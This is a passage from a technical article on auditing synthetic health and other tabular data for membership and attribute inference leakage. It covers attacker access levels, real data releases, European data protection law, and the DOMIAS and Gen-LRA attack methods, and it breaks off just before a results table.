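# Measuring membership and attribute leakage from a shared generative model using only its samples

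## What is shared, and what can leak from it

Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a statistical model, known as a generator, that an organisation has fitted to real records, such as those of its patients or customers. The organisation then shares the artificial records in place of the real ones. Part of the appeal is legal, because truly anonymous synthetic data would fall outside the European Union's data protection law, as Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Synthetic is all you need*. But a given synthetic file may not be truly anonymous, since the generator was fitted to real people's records and its output can retain traces of individuals. A privacy audit is an attempt to find those traces before others do.

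Suppose a hospital publishes a file of synthetic cancer records. An insurer already holds an applicant's age, district, smoking history and blood results, and wants to know whether her real record was in the data used to produce the file. Everyone in those data had cancer, so confirming that her record was included would reveal her diagnosis. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing synthetic tables, uses much the same scenario as its classic example. This attack is called membership inference, and it aims to determine whether a target record, meaning the real record of the person in question, was in the generator's training data.

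How much learning that someone is in a dataset reveals about them depends on what its members have in common. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* gives the example of a dataset of HIV-positive patients, where membership discloses the infection. An insurer would learn very little from someone's membership in a general health survey. Researchers still run membership attacks on such data because a successful attack is a warning that more damaging ones may work too.

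*Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes Simulacrum, a public, synthetic version of England's national cancer data, which cover more than 98% of the people diagnosed and treated there. Researchers write and debug their analysis code on Simulacrum, and staff with clearance then run the code on the real data. As a precaution, Simulacrum's makers worked from summaries of groups of at least 50 similar patients, according to Health Data Insight's *Protecting patient confidentiality*. The hospital in the example instead fits its generator to the individual records, which is riskier but more common in the research literature.

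### How a generator comes to give people away

To make synthetic data, the organisation first uses a fitting procedure 𝒢 to turn the private table *D* into a generator Φ = 𝒢(*D*), then draws as many independent rows from Φ as it likes. If the generator is a Bayesian network, the type behind Simulacrum, the fitting procedure arranges the columns in a graph, with arrows running from, say, age and sex to tumour type, and from tumour type to stage. For each column, it estimates a table of probabilities given the columns that point to it. Sampling starts at the top of the graph and fills in one column after another. Other generators use neural networks in place of the probability tables, but an outsider still receives rows.

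Ideally the generator captures how cancer records are distributed in the population and nothing about who was in the sample. In practice it may overfit, placing more probability near its training records than the population warrants. Memorisation is the extreme case, where it produces near copies of particular records. To see how this happens in a Bayesian network, suppose that the training data contain only one man under 40 with breast cancer, and that the table for tumour stage depends on age, sex and tumour type. Without smoothing, the table's stage probabilities for such men come from that one patient, so every synthetic man under 40 with breast cancer has his stage.

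Neural generators are harder to interpret, but the same thing happens in them. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) cites earlier findings that a generator called TVAE overfitted to the minority class in a medical dataset, and that another, Tab-DDPM, heavily replicated the training records of certain demographic groups in US census data. So the risk is uneven, and it tends to be higher for people with few close neighbours in the data. The hospital can't count on a better generator to remove the problem either. Across 48 datasets and nine types of generator, Ward and colleagues found that the generators with the most useful output also leaked the most.

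A synthetic row that matches a real patient is a leak only if the row is more likely to appear when that patient's record is in the training data than when it is left out. The hospital therefore can't find leaks just by searching its file for matches, as Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) explain in *TAPAS*, another toolbox of attacks. A 70-year-old woman with a common tumour at a common stage will turn up in the synthetic file whether or not any particular such woman was in the training data.

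### The membership game

Researchers turn that comparison into a game between a challenger, who holds the real data, and an attacker. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of how the field defines privacy attacks, set out the general version. For a synthetic release it runs like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set *T* of *n* records from a population.
2. The challenger fits a generator to *T*.
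3. The challenger draws synthetic records *S* from the generator and releases them.
4. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads it picks a record at random from *T* (a member); on tails it draws a fresh record from the population (a non-member). It passes this target record *x*\* to the attacker and keeps the result of the coin to itself.
5. The attacker computes a score *f*(*x*\*), where a higher score means "more likely a member". One simple score is how close the nearest synthetic record lies to *x*\*.
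6. The attacker guesses "member" if *f*(*x*\*) exceeds a threshold γ and "non-member" otherwise, and wins if the guess matches the coin.

An attacker who never opens the file wins half the time. Winning reliably more often than that means that the release leaks membership.

An auditor usually cannot draw new patients from the population, so the hospital splits its records, fits the generator to one part, and holds out the rest as known non-members. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes a public contest that worked this way. For each generator, contestants received a set of records, exactly half of them members, and had to identify the members. Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, studied a case even closer to the hospital example. They fitted 11 generators to gene-activity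 measurements from two groups of cancer patients, one of about 1,000 people and one of about 5,000, and attacked the output using a mix of training and held-out patients. The more expressive neural generators did well on medical usefulness but were often easier to attack.

Step 4 should allow the fresh record to match a row in *T*, because different people in a table can have identical rows. If matches are excluded, a very common row can hardly ever turn up as a non-member, and the attacker can exploit this. Salem and colleagues give an extreme case in which half the population shares a single row. That row is almost certainly in *T* unless the training set is tiny, so an attacker who says "member" only when it appears wins about three rounds in four without looking at the synthetic data. A hospital whose table has a few coarse columns (age band, sex, region) could mistake the same effect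 for leakage.

In the attribute game, the attacker tries to infer a missing value in a person's record. For example, the insurer may already know that the applicant was one of the hospital's patients and now want her tumour stage. The challenger provides her record without that column, and the attacker wins by filling it in correctly. This attack, called attribute inference, is harder to judge because stage is correlated with age and treatment. Anyone who learns those general patterns from the file can guess fairly well about patients who were never in it, and the file is published to convey such patterns. *An assessment of synthetic data generation, use and disclosure*, which deals with Canadian privacy law, therefore counts only what an adversary can infer about a person that it could not have inferred had her record been left out.

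### What the attacker can see

Step 3 of the game leaves open how much the hospital gives away. Three levels of access cover most cases.

With **full parameters**, the attacker holds the fitted generator itself, including its probability tables or network weights. The usual name is white-box access.

With **query access**, the attacker can draw as many samples as it wants but cannot inspect the model. The hospital would give this access if it ran a website that generated synthetic patients on demand.

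With **dataset-only access**, the attacker has one fixed file of synthetic records. If only four rows are close to the applicant's record, the insurer has only those four to work with. With query access, it could keep drawing samples until it had a good estimate of how often the generator produces records that close.

Both query access and dataset-only access count as black-box access because the parameters stay hidden. In most research on machine-learning privacy, a "query" means submitting a record to a model and reading off how confidently the model classifies it. A tabular generator typically provides no such confidence score. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of membership inference against generative models, stressed that this makes the attack harder. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses "full black-box" for the setting in which a passive attacker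 sees only generated samples.

The literature names attack settings inconsistently, so a reader who relies on the names will compare results that have little to do with each other. Ward and colleagues complain about this in a footnote. Authors use one label to cover three separate matters: how many samples the attacker can get, whether it knows the algorithm, and whether it holds other real records. The meaning of a label can therefore differ widely between papers. *MIA-EPT* (2025) and *Risk In Context* (2025) both use the term "black-box", but the first presents an attack based on how well a record's columns can be predicted from one another, while the second tests the privacy of large pretrained models that generate tables.

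| Work | Name for the setting | Samples | Algorithm known? | Real records besides the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | black-box, no auxiliary knowledge | on request | no | unlabelled list of suspects |
| Guépin and colleagues | black-box | on request | yes | none |
| Guépin and colleagues | published | one file | yes | none |
| Houssiau and colleagues | black-box | one file | yes | specified separately |
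| Houssiau and colleagues | no-box | one file | no | specified separately |
| *MIA-EPT* | black-box | one file | yes | data resembling the training set |
| *Risk In Context* | black box | one file | no | none |
| Ward and colleagues, *Synth-MIA* | no-box | one file | no | none |
| Ward and colleagues, *Privacy Auditing* | no-box | one file | no | reference data |

The last two rows come from overlapping teams in the same year. It is safest to ignore the label and look for the paragraph that lists what the attacker has.

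### An attacker with no auxiliary data

Auxiliary data are real records that the attacker holds besides its targets. They may be known members of the training set, or reference data, which come from the same population but were not used in training. Many attacks depend on them, either to judge how common a record is or to train shadow models (practice generators whose members the attacker knows). They can be hard to obtain for specialised medical data, and the insurer has none in the strictest version of the example.

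The attacker still has the applicant's record and can see from the file which columns exist and what values they take. Work described as using "no auxiliary data" also gives the attacker various other information. In the attack by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker knows the size *n* of the training set and has a list of suspects, some of whom were members, without knowing which. It scores everyone on the list and names the top *n*. In the experiments by Guépin and colleagues, the attacker knows the fitting procedure and the number of training records, which equals the number of rows in the published file. Neither assumption is far-fetched. For instance, it is public knowledge that a Bayesian network was used for Simulacrum.

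Still, the list and the training-set size matter because together they substitute for the threshold γ. An insurer with a single applicant and no list gets only one score, and has little basis for judging what a non-member would have scored. The hospital's auditor can make that comparison using the held-out records. An audit can therefore show that scores separate members from non-members even when a particular outsider would not know what threshold to use.

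### Three terms for the results

The **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Computing the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

The **true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate** is the share of members an attack correctly identifies when its threshold is set so that it wrongly labels only a fixed share of non-members as members, such as one in a thousand. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for reporting it at such low false positive rates, because an attack that reliably exposes even a few people has succeeded.

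**Differential privacy** is a mathematical guarantee about the procedure that produces the output. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A common looser version also allows a small additional difference, δ. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that organisations obtain this guarantee by adding random noise. A smaller ε makes the guarantee stronger. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 55 at ε = 4, a setting that Öztürk and colleagues call relatively weak.

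## Matching the attacker to the way the data are shared

Testing an attack is useful to the hospital only if a real outsider could run it. The auditor therefore first determines what outsiders will see, which depends on how the hospital shares the data. Most sharing follows one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it exposes | Who can reach it | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published synthetic file | One fixed set of rows, plus the owner's documentation | Anyone | Dataset-only |
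| Sampling interface | As many rows as the operator allows | Registered users, or anyone | Query |
| Downloadable generator | Weights and code, and so unlimited samples | Anyone who downloads it | Full parameters |
| Controlled research environment | A synthetic file inside a monitored system | Approved researchers | Dataset-only, for those researchers |
| By-product | Explanations or predictions from a model fitted to real or synthetic records | That model's customers or users | Depends on the by-product |

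### Published files

Simulacrum, the synthetic version of England's cancer data, is a very open release. A visitor fills in the form on Health Data Insight's *Download the Simulacrum* page, confirms an email address and receives a link within the hour. According to Health Data Insight's *Available data*, the latest version contains 1,871,605 synthetic patients with diagnoses from 2016 to 2019.

The samples alone would give an attacker dataset-only access, but an attacker would have more than the rows. Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data generation method* explains that staff work out which patient characteristics go together, tabulate the patients in groups known as data cubes, and then sample synthetic patients from the cubes. For version 1.0.0, they also released the cubes. These contain the frequencies used for sampling, so anyone who downloaded them had something very close to the fitted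 generator. An auditor of that version should have tested the cubes, because the synthetic file could add little to the information in them.

Health Data Insight considers the cubes anonymous, and has a reasonable case. Every group contains at least 50 patients, so the record of a single young man with breast cancer could not set the stage of every synthetic patient like him. Health Data Insight also argues that nobody can reverse the procedure because the sampling is random. This argument is weaker because all generators sample at random, including those that leak.

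The older version 1.2.0 is still on the download page and covers diagnoses from 2013 to 2017. People diagnosed in 2016 or 2017 may therefore have contributed to both files. An attacker can combine the two, and an auditor who tests each file separately would miss whatever the combination reveals.

Simulacrum also consists of several linked tables, with tumours, treatments and genetic tests alongside the patients, so one person can account for many rows. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, show how testing one table at a time can miss a leak. They built an artificial example with customers and transactions, in which the number of transactions linked to a customer revealed membership. An attack on the customer's whole set of linked rows had an AUC of 0.999, while attacks on single tables did no better than guessing. They designed the example to make this point, so it isn't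 evidence of how common such leaks are. In the MIDST contest, which included linked tables, the winner used only the main one. Still, the auditor of a multi-table release needs to define the target record as everything the release could reveal about a person, rather than as a single row.

Israel's Ministry of Health also published a file, but with a formal privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) describes the file, which was released in February 2024 and contains 165,915 records based on births in 2014. The ministry made its method public, and the procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = 9.98. At that ε, one person's record could in principle make some outputs about 21,600 times more likely. The real leakage may be far smaller, because ε is only an upper bound, but an audit is still needed because the bound is so high.

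### Interfaces and downloadable generators

A hospital might offer a sampling interface if its users want more synthetic records than there were real ones, for example to train a machine-learning model. Guépin and colleagues give this as one way query access could arise. If the interface also accepts conditions, such as "women over 70 with lung tumours", an insurer can concentrate its draws on records like the applicant's. The operator can limit the number of draws, but users can pool their draws.

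Letting people sample from a generator through an interface may leak little more about membership than publishing a file of its samples. When Guépin and colleagues let their attacker draw freely from the generator, it guessed membership correctly 65.5% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% when it had only a published file as large as the training set. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so in this experiment most of the attacker's advantage was available from the file alone. The researchers chose target records that were likely to be vulnerable, used two fairly simple types of generator and told the attacker the fitting procedure, so the gap could be wider for other releases.

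A downloadable generator gives users the model itself as well as its samples. *medigan* (2022) presents a free Python package for sharing pretrained generators of medical images. The download for one of them, which alters the apparent breast density in a mammogram, contains the model's weights, its architecture and the code for generating images, according to medigan's *Generative Models* page. The short command for producing images looks like a request to a remote service, but the model runs on the user's own computer.

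This is full-parameter access, even if the user never opens the weights file. Sample-only attacks still work, because the attacker can draw as many samples as they like. But an audit that uses only these attacks gives just a lower bound on the risk, since someone with the weights can also examine how the model processes a particular image. The density model takes an existing mammogram as input, so an attacker could submit the target's own scan and study the result.

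### Controlled access

Some owners release synthetic records only to people they approve. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which supplies UK general practice records to researchers, has produced a synthetic cardiovascular disease dataset of 499,344 patients (CPRD, 2020). Anyone who wants it must apply, according to *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research*, an announcement by MHRA, the medicines regulator that runs CPRD. HDR UK's catalogue entry, *CPRD Cardiovascular Disease Synthetic Dataset* (2020), estimates that access takes one to two months and lists conditions that include research use only, no linkage to other data, and limits on who may use the dataset and for how long.

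The conditions change who the attacker could be, but an approved user still has a fixed file, which is dataset-only access. A trusted research environment restricts users further by requiring them to analyse the data inside a secure system, where staff typically check results before release. An insurer's employee who gained access would still have to bring in the applicant's record and take out a score. CPRD runs such an environment for its real records. UCLH, a London hospital trust, has proposed classifying synthetic data by the risk tiers used to design these environments. Such controls become more likely as the synthetic data become more faithful to the real data. According to a project page from NHSX, the former digital unit of England's health service, high-fidelity synthetic datasets often end up needing data-sharing agreements.

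Approved users can also be better equipped to attack than the public. Under one type of licence, CPRD lets an organisation's nominated users work directly with real primary care records for 12 months. If that organisation also obtains the synthetic dataset, it has an advantage the public lacks, because it holds real records from a closely related population. The ban on linkage would probably prohibit an attack, but it wouldn't make one technically harder. An audit for this kind of release should therefore include an attacker with reference data, while an audit of the same file for general publication might reasonably start without one.

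In *High-fidelity synthetic patient data applications and privacy considerations*, Myles and colleagues recommend combining protections during generation with an assessment of re-identification risk afterwards. This seems right, because access controls reduce the number of possible attackers but not how much the file leaks to those who have access.

### By-products

An organisation can leak information about its training data even if it releases neither synthetic records nor a generator. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank may offer a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar profile that the model would have accepted, perhaps with a higher income or a smaller loan. Each applicant sees only a few of these, but someone who collects thousands, such as a broker acting for many applicants, has a table of realistic records that a model trained on real people's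 data helped to produce.

Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, treated a collection of counterfactuals as a synthetic dataset. They trained models on four datasets, generated up to 10,000 counterfactuals per method and ran a combination of six attacks. The attacker had 500 reference records but never queried the model. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.69. The highest values came from the smallest dataset, which describes 6,172 people in the US criminal justice system. On the two large income datasets, no result exceeded 0.514.

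Explanations can leak training records even when the attack's AUC is that close to guessing. One of the methods returns real training records as its "counterfactuals", yet its AUC on one of the income datasets was only 0.509. The AUC averages over all the members tested, most of whom may never appear in the collection. The leak was somewhat easier to see when the threshold was set to flag 1% of non-members, because the attack then correctly identified 3.1% of members.

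Babaei and colleagues conclude that explanations leak more when they resemble the training data more closely, but their results only partly support this. The highest AUC, 0.694, came from a method that modifies the applicant's own profile and never reproduced a training record exactly. Dataset size seems to be the more consistent factor, although four datasets are too few to be sure.

A classifier trained on synthetic data exposes even less. Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (*Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*, 2026) wanted to let others analyse photographs of protests without exposing the protesters. They fitted a generator to real photographs, trained a classifier on its output, and assumed that only the classifier would be public. The attacker submits a photograph and guesses "member" if the classifier labels it with very high confidence. These guesses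 were correct about 53 to 54% of the time, compared with 59 to 62% for a classifier trained on the real photographs.

The comparison is encouraging, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret. Half of the test photographs came from the dataset used to build the classifier, and half from a separate news collection. The classifier could be more confident about any photograph from the dataset it was trained to imitate, whether or not that photograph was used in training. A cleaner test would take both halves from the same source.

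An auditor needs different attacks for the two by-products. A collection of counterfactuals is a table of artificial records, so attacks designed for synthetic files apply directly. The classifier returns a confidence score for each submitted photograph but no samples, so auditing it requires the older attacks on classifiers.

### Does the attacker know the algorithm?

An attacker who knows how the hospital fitted its generator can train shadow models the same way. Researchers disagree about whether an audit should assume the attacker knows this.

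Ward and colleagues argue in *Synth-MIA* that the most realistic attacker has the published file, perhaps some reference data, and no information about the generator. In *Privacy Auditing*, they add that a data owner can trivially defeat shadow-model attacks by withholding the algorithm, and they cite earlier evidence that disclosing it increases leakage. In *Finding Connections*, they extend the argument to interfaces, which they say data owners generally don't provide.

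The releases described above don't match this description very well. Health Data Insight explains its method on its website and links to a white paper with the technical details. The regulator's announcement of the CPRD datasets links to a technical description, and the catalogue entry cites a paper on the method. Israel's ministry published its method too, and medigan distributes the models themselves. All four releases are meant to support research, and a company that sells synthetic customer data may well disclose less about its method. But for public health data, one of the main uses of synthetic records, an attacker who knows the general method seems to be the normal case.

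The owners have good reasons to publish their method, because researchers who knew nothing about it would have trouble telling which patterns in the data to trust. Health Data Insight's *Background* page warns that Simulacrum captures complex statistical relationships less well, and that nobody should draw epidemiological conclusions from it alone. Its account of the method adds that records for rarer cancers may look unrealistic because of the 50-patient minimum. With differential privacy, researchers also need to know roughly how much noise the procedure added, or they may mistake the noise for a real difference between groups.

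An attacker may learn which algorithm a hospital used even if the hospital doesn't announce it. The number of popular tabular generators is limited, and many have public code. An attacker could fit several of them to the released file and keep the one whose output has the same quirks. How often this would work needs to be tested, but I wouldn't assume that it never would. The algorithm's name could also appear in a job advert, a conference talk or a contract. The hospital can't recall a file that people have already copied, so the algorithm would have to stay secret for as long as the diagnoses remain sensitive.

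Ward and colleagues have a stronger point about the details. Health Data Insight's staff used both computation and their knowledge of cancer to decide which characteristics belong together. A reader of the public description would have to guess many of those choices, and shadow models built on wrong guesses may behave quite differently from the real generator. Attackers in published experiments often have the exact code, which makes them stronger than most real attackers.

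Ward and colleagues also object that auditing *N* targets with *M* shadow models for each can require training (*N* + 1) × *M* generators. With 1,000 targets and 100 models each, that comes to 100,100. This is a serious obstacle for the hospital's auditor, who has to test many patients. An insurer with one applicant would need only 200, which is manageable for a simple Bayesian network, though perhaps not for a large neural generator that takes hours to train.

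It is also hard to treat one side's attacker as the realistic one, because neither is simply weaker than the other. The attack proposed in *Privacy Auditing* needs reference data but doesn't use the algorithm, while the attacker in the experiments by Guépin and colleagues has the algorithm but no reference data. For a rare cancer, the hospital's algorithm may be much easier to find than a second set of comparable patients. For a general population survey, the reference data may well be easier to find.

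The auditor should assume that the attacker knows whatever the owner has published or plans to publish, including the algorithm. If the hospital intends to keep the algorithm secret, its auditor should test attacks with and without knowledge of it. The difference between the results gives some idea of how much of the hospital's protection depends on that secrecy.

### Which attackers the law counts

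European data protection law also takes into account which attackers are realistic. Guépin and colleagues point out that, under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) or by another person. Objective factors such as the cost, the time required and the technology available help determine which means are reasonably likely. A person is therefore not identifiable merely because an attack is conceivable, but may be identifiable even if nobody has attempted one.

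The attacker's assumed resources therefore matter legally. A hospital could dismiss an attack that needs thousands of comparable cancer records by saying that hardly anyone has them. Guépin and colleagues argue that an attack using only synthetic data comes closer to being "reasonably likely". This is their opinion, and their attacker still needs to know the fitting procedure. If the hospital has published that procedure, the main remaining obstacle is computing time.

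Membership inference is an awkward fit for a test about identification, because the attacker starts with a known person and learns something about her. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, nevertheless includes membership and attribute inference among the attacks that a developer's tests should cover. The opinion was adopted in December 2024 and concerns AI models developed with personal data.

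Under the opinion, such models are not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set directly from the model, or obtain their data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators apply the "reasonably likely" standard to both routes and should also consider people who were never supposed to have access.

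The board expects the depth of testing to depend on the setting. A model that only a hospital's employees can use may face a narrower range of attacks than one on a public website. The part of the opinion about queries clearly covers a sampling interface. A published file isn't a model, so the hospital has to apply Recital 26 to the file itself. The opinion is still a useful guide, since the file contains the same kind of output that queries would produce.

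In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors after a Spanish bank collapsed. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the board had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

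The court held that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. They may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the board's duty to inform people applied when it collected the comments, and depended on whether the board itself could identify them. It therefore couldn't rely on Deloitte's inability to identify anyone. The case fell under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

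The ruling helps the hospital most when it knows who will receive the synthetic data. It could argue that researchers in a secure environment, with no real records to compare and no way to export rows, have no reasonable means of identifying patients. It would have to make that case for the researchers it admits, including any who hold real records under another licence. The argument is much harder for a public download, because the recipients could include an insurer with an applicant's medical history. The court also recognised that data which look impersonal in one organisation's hands can become personal when that organisation passes them to someone who can identify people.

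In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if a later recipient might have such means. The European Parliament and the member states must adopt the change before it becomes law, so a hospital should check the current wording of Article 4(1) before relying on the proposed definition. The change would matter mainly to recipients, since the hospital would still hold the original records. Simulacrum and the CPRD datasets come under UK law, where the inherited "reasonably likely" test applies but the 2025 ruling is not binding.

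## What extra data attacks usually need, and what it buys

Most published attacks need information beyond the synthetic file and the target record, and some of it is much easier to get than the rest.

Attacks most often need reference data. An attacker might find similar records in open datasets or pay someone to collect them, as Ward and colleagues suggest in *Privacy Auditing*. The insurer in the hospital example may have some in its own claims files. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that a cautious data owner should assume the attacker has plenty, because the owner can't stop anyone from collecting similar records. This assumption is weakest when the training data cover nearly everyone. With Simulacrum, for example, hardly any patients from the same years are left over, so an attacker would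 have to use data from another country or period, where cancer may be recorded differently.

Known members are harder to find. van Breugel and colleagues point out that an attacker who has a list of them is benefiting from an earlier privacy breach. That seems slightly too strong, since some patients talk publicly about taking part in a named study, but an attacker would rarely find more than a handful this way. Known non-members are easier to find because anyone diagnosed after the hospital extracted its data qualifies, although these people also differ from members in their diagnosis dates and perhaps their treatment. Hayes and colleagues used both known members and known non-members to strengthen their attack.

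The fitting algorithm is often public, but the exact settings are harder to find. To train shadow models, an attacker also needs enough comparable records and computing time. Ready-made shadow models that come with their training data are essentially found only in contests, because a hospital would not publish extra generators along with the real patient records used to train them.

Some attacks also use the share of targets who are members. In experiments this share is often exactly half, but an insurer reviewing applications wouldn't know it.

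### Why closeness alone misleads

Suppose the insurer counts how many synthetic records closely resemble each of two applicants. It also has 10,000 reference records, the same number as in the synthetic file. These figures are invented.

| Applicant | Similar synthetic records | Similar reference records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 70 with a common tumour | 400 | 410 | 0.98 |
| Man of 38 with breast cancer | 6 | 2 | 3 |

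The insurer has more reason to suspect that the man is a member, even though he has only six synthetic neighbours and the woman has hundreds. His six are three times as many as the insurer would expect from the reference data, while her hundreds only reflect how common cases like hers are. Going by closeness alone, the insurer would think the woman far more likely to be a member.

DOMIAS, the attack that van Breugel and colleagues propose, uses this ratio as its score:

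score(*x*) = *p*_S(*x*) / *p*_R(*x*)

*p*_S(*x*) and *p*_R(*x*) are the estimated densities of synthetic and reference records around the target *x*. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the generator has overfitted near *x*. A ratio close to 1 doesn't rule out membership, because the woman could be a member whose record had no visible effect on the synthetic data. Ratios for rare records are also sensitive to small changes in the reference data. With four similar reference records instead of two, the man's score would fall from 3 to 1.5.

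Dividing by the reference density also keeps the arbitrary choice of measurement scale from affecting the result. If the insurer converts a blood marker to a logarithmic scale, some records move closer together and others move apart, so an attack based on *p*_S alone can classify the same record differently. The conversion multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

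van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on California housing data, using the neural generator TVAE. It beat five versions of earlier attacks across a range of training-set sizes and training times. They then varied the ingredients and found that most of the improvement came from the reference data. Replacing a simple density estimator with a neural one helped less, and only when there was enough data. All the attacks fell almost to guessing when the training set was large.

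In a second experiment, on about 40,000 heart-failure patients, DOMIAS was much more accurate for a minority taking a particular type of blood-pressure drug than for patients in general. Most of the competing attacks made this minority look safer than average. Attacks that rely on closeness miss this risk because they give low scores to anyone in a sparse region, where generators are most prone to overfit. An auditor who tests only such attacks could therefore conclude that these patients are safer than average when they are at greater risk.

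### What a poor reference set is worth

The reference data need not be very good. Van Breugel and colleagues replaced *p*_R with a bell-shaped distribution based on high-level statistics and got better results than attacks without any reference. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues cite that work and say that even artificial reference sets built from histograms improve attacks. An insurer with no real cancer records could do something similar with published statistics on tumour type by age and sex. This would miss many of the relationships between columns, but it would show that breast cancer is rare in men. The claim that an attacker has "no reference data" is therefore weaker when good public statistics exist.

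van Breugel and colleagues also found that real reference records still helped when they came from a moderately different population. A larger mismatch causes a different problem. If the insurer used the general population as its reference, practically every cancer patient would get a high ratio, because the hospital's file contains far more people like them. The attack would then be detecting cancer rather than membership.

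Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks*, show how much an attack's measured success can depend on where the non-members come from. They reasoned that the owner of a large generator would probably train it on its whole dataset, leaving an attacker no unused images from the same source. Their attacker therefore trains a classifier to distinguish generated images from a similar public collection, and labels a target "member" if it resembles the generated ones. For a generator trained on one set of celebrity faces, the AUC exceeded 0.99 when the non-members came from another set of faces, but fell to about 0.54 when they came from the same celebrity set.

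The attack's original success evidently came mostly from telling two photo collections apart. The same may have happened in the test on protest photographs. Testing on held-out records from the hospital's own table avoids this problem, even if the attacker's reference data come from somewhere else.

### Measuring the target's influence on nearby samples

Gen-LRA, the attack that Ward and colleagues propose in *Privacy Auditing*, needs the same information as DOMIAS but combines it differently. It relies on a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every record and averages the curves. For a target *x*\*, the attacker does the following:

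1. Fit a density estimate to the *m* reference records.
2. Add *x*\* to the reference records and fit the estimate again.
3. Find the *k* synthetic records nearest to *x*\*.
4. Compute how much the addition of *x*\* raises the log-likelihood of those *k* records. This is the score.

If the generator memorised the target, several synthetic records should lie close to it, and adding its bell curve will make them look more probable. Ward and colleagues use *k* = 10 by default. An auditor has the labels needed to tune *k*, which a real attacker lacks, and can try many values with almost no extra work.

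The score also has a simple approximate form. Write *K*_h(*s* − *x*\*) for the height, at a synthetic record *s*, of a bell curve of width *h* centred on the target. Adding the target changes the estimated density at *s* to

[*m* · *p*_R(*s*) + *K*_h(*s* − *x*\*)] / (*m* + 1).

Dividing by the old density *p*_R(*s*), taking logarithms and using the fact that log(1 + *u*) is close to *u* when *u* is small gives

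score(*x*\*) ≈ 1/(*m* + 1) × Σ [*K*_h(*s* − *x*\*) / *p*_R(*s*) − 1],

where the sum runs over the *k* nearest synthetic records. A synthetic record adds a lot to the score if it is close to the target and lies where reference records are scarce. With 999 reference records, for example, a neighbour at which the target's bell curve is 51 times as high as the reference density adds 0.05. A synthetic record far from the target subtracts 0.001, which is why the attack ignores all but the nearest.

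Judging by its formula, Gen-LRA seems more closely related to DOMIAS than Ward and colleagues imply. They say that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis because it checks whether the synthetic data are unusually dense around the target, not whether the target record influenced them. But if Gen-LRA summed its ratios over the whole synthetic file, both attacks used the same bell curves, and the reference density were roughly constant near the target, the sum would equal the DOMIAS score multiplied by the number of synthetic records. In practice, Gen-LRA differs by measuring the reference density at the synthetic neighbours and leaving out distant records.

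### How much difference the method makes

Ward and colleagues compared the attacks in a simulation where they controlled the memorisation. They drew 500 training records, 500 non-members and 500 reference records from the same 40-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. Each of the 500 synthetic records was either a fresh draw from that distribution or a noisy copy of a random training record. They varied the share of copies and the amount of noise, and the results with half the records copied fell into three regimes:

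- **Near-exact copies.** When the noise was less than about 0.7 times the natural spread of each column, DOMIAS, a simple nearest-record attack and Gen-LRA with *k* = 1 all had an AUC of about 0.69. They caught about 40% of members without a single false accusation. This is practically everyone they could have caught, since 250 random copies of 500 records should leave about 61% of them uncopied. Gen-LRA with *k* = 10 caught fewer, because the other nine neighbours added only noise.
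- **Approximate copies.** With noise between 0.7 and 1.5 times the natural spread, DOMIAS and the nearest-record attack collapsed. Gen-LRA with *k* = 10 did best, because several synthetic records near the target each carried a little evidence.
- **Diffuse copies.** Above about 1.5, every attack was reduced to guessing.

When all the synthetic records were copies and the noise equalled the natural spread, Gen-LRA with *k* = 10 reached an AUC of about 0.81. The simulation uses the same model of overfitting as the theory behind Gen-LRA. Its generator memorises all training records equally, whereas real generators tend to memorise unusual records more. The simulation shows when each attack should work, but it doesn't show how often those conditions arise.

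Ward and colleagues ran nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets that nine types of generator produced from 35 real tables. The results for five of the attacks show how much the reference data contributed. The last two columns give each measure's average over the 100 runs with the most leakage by that measure.

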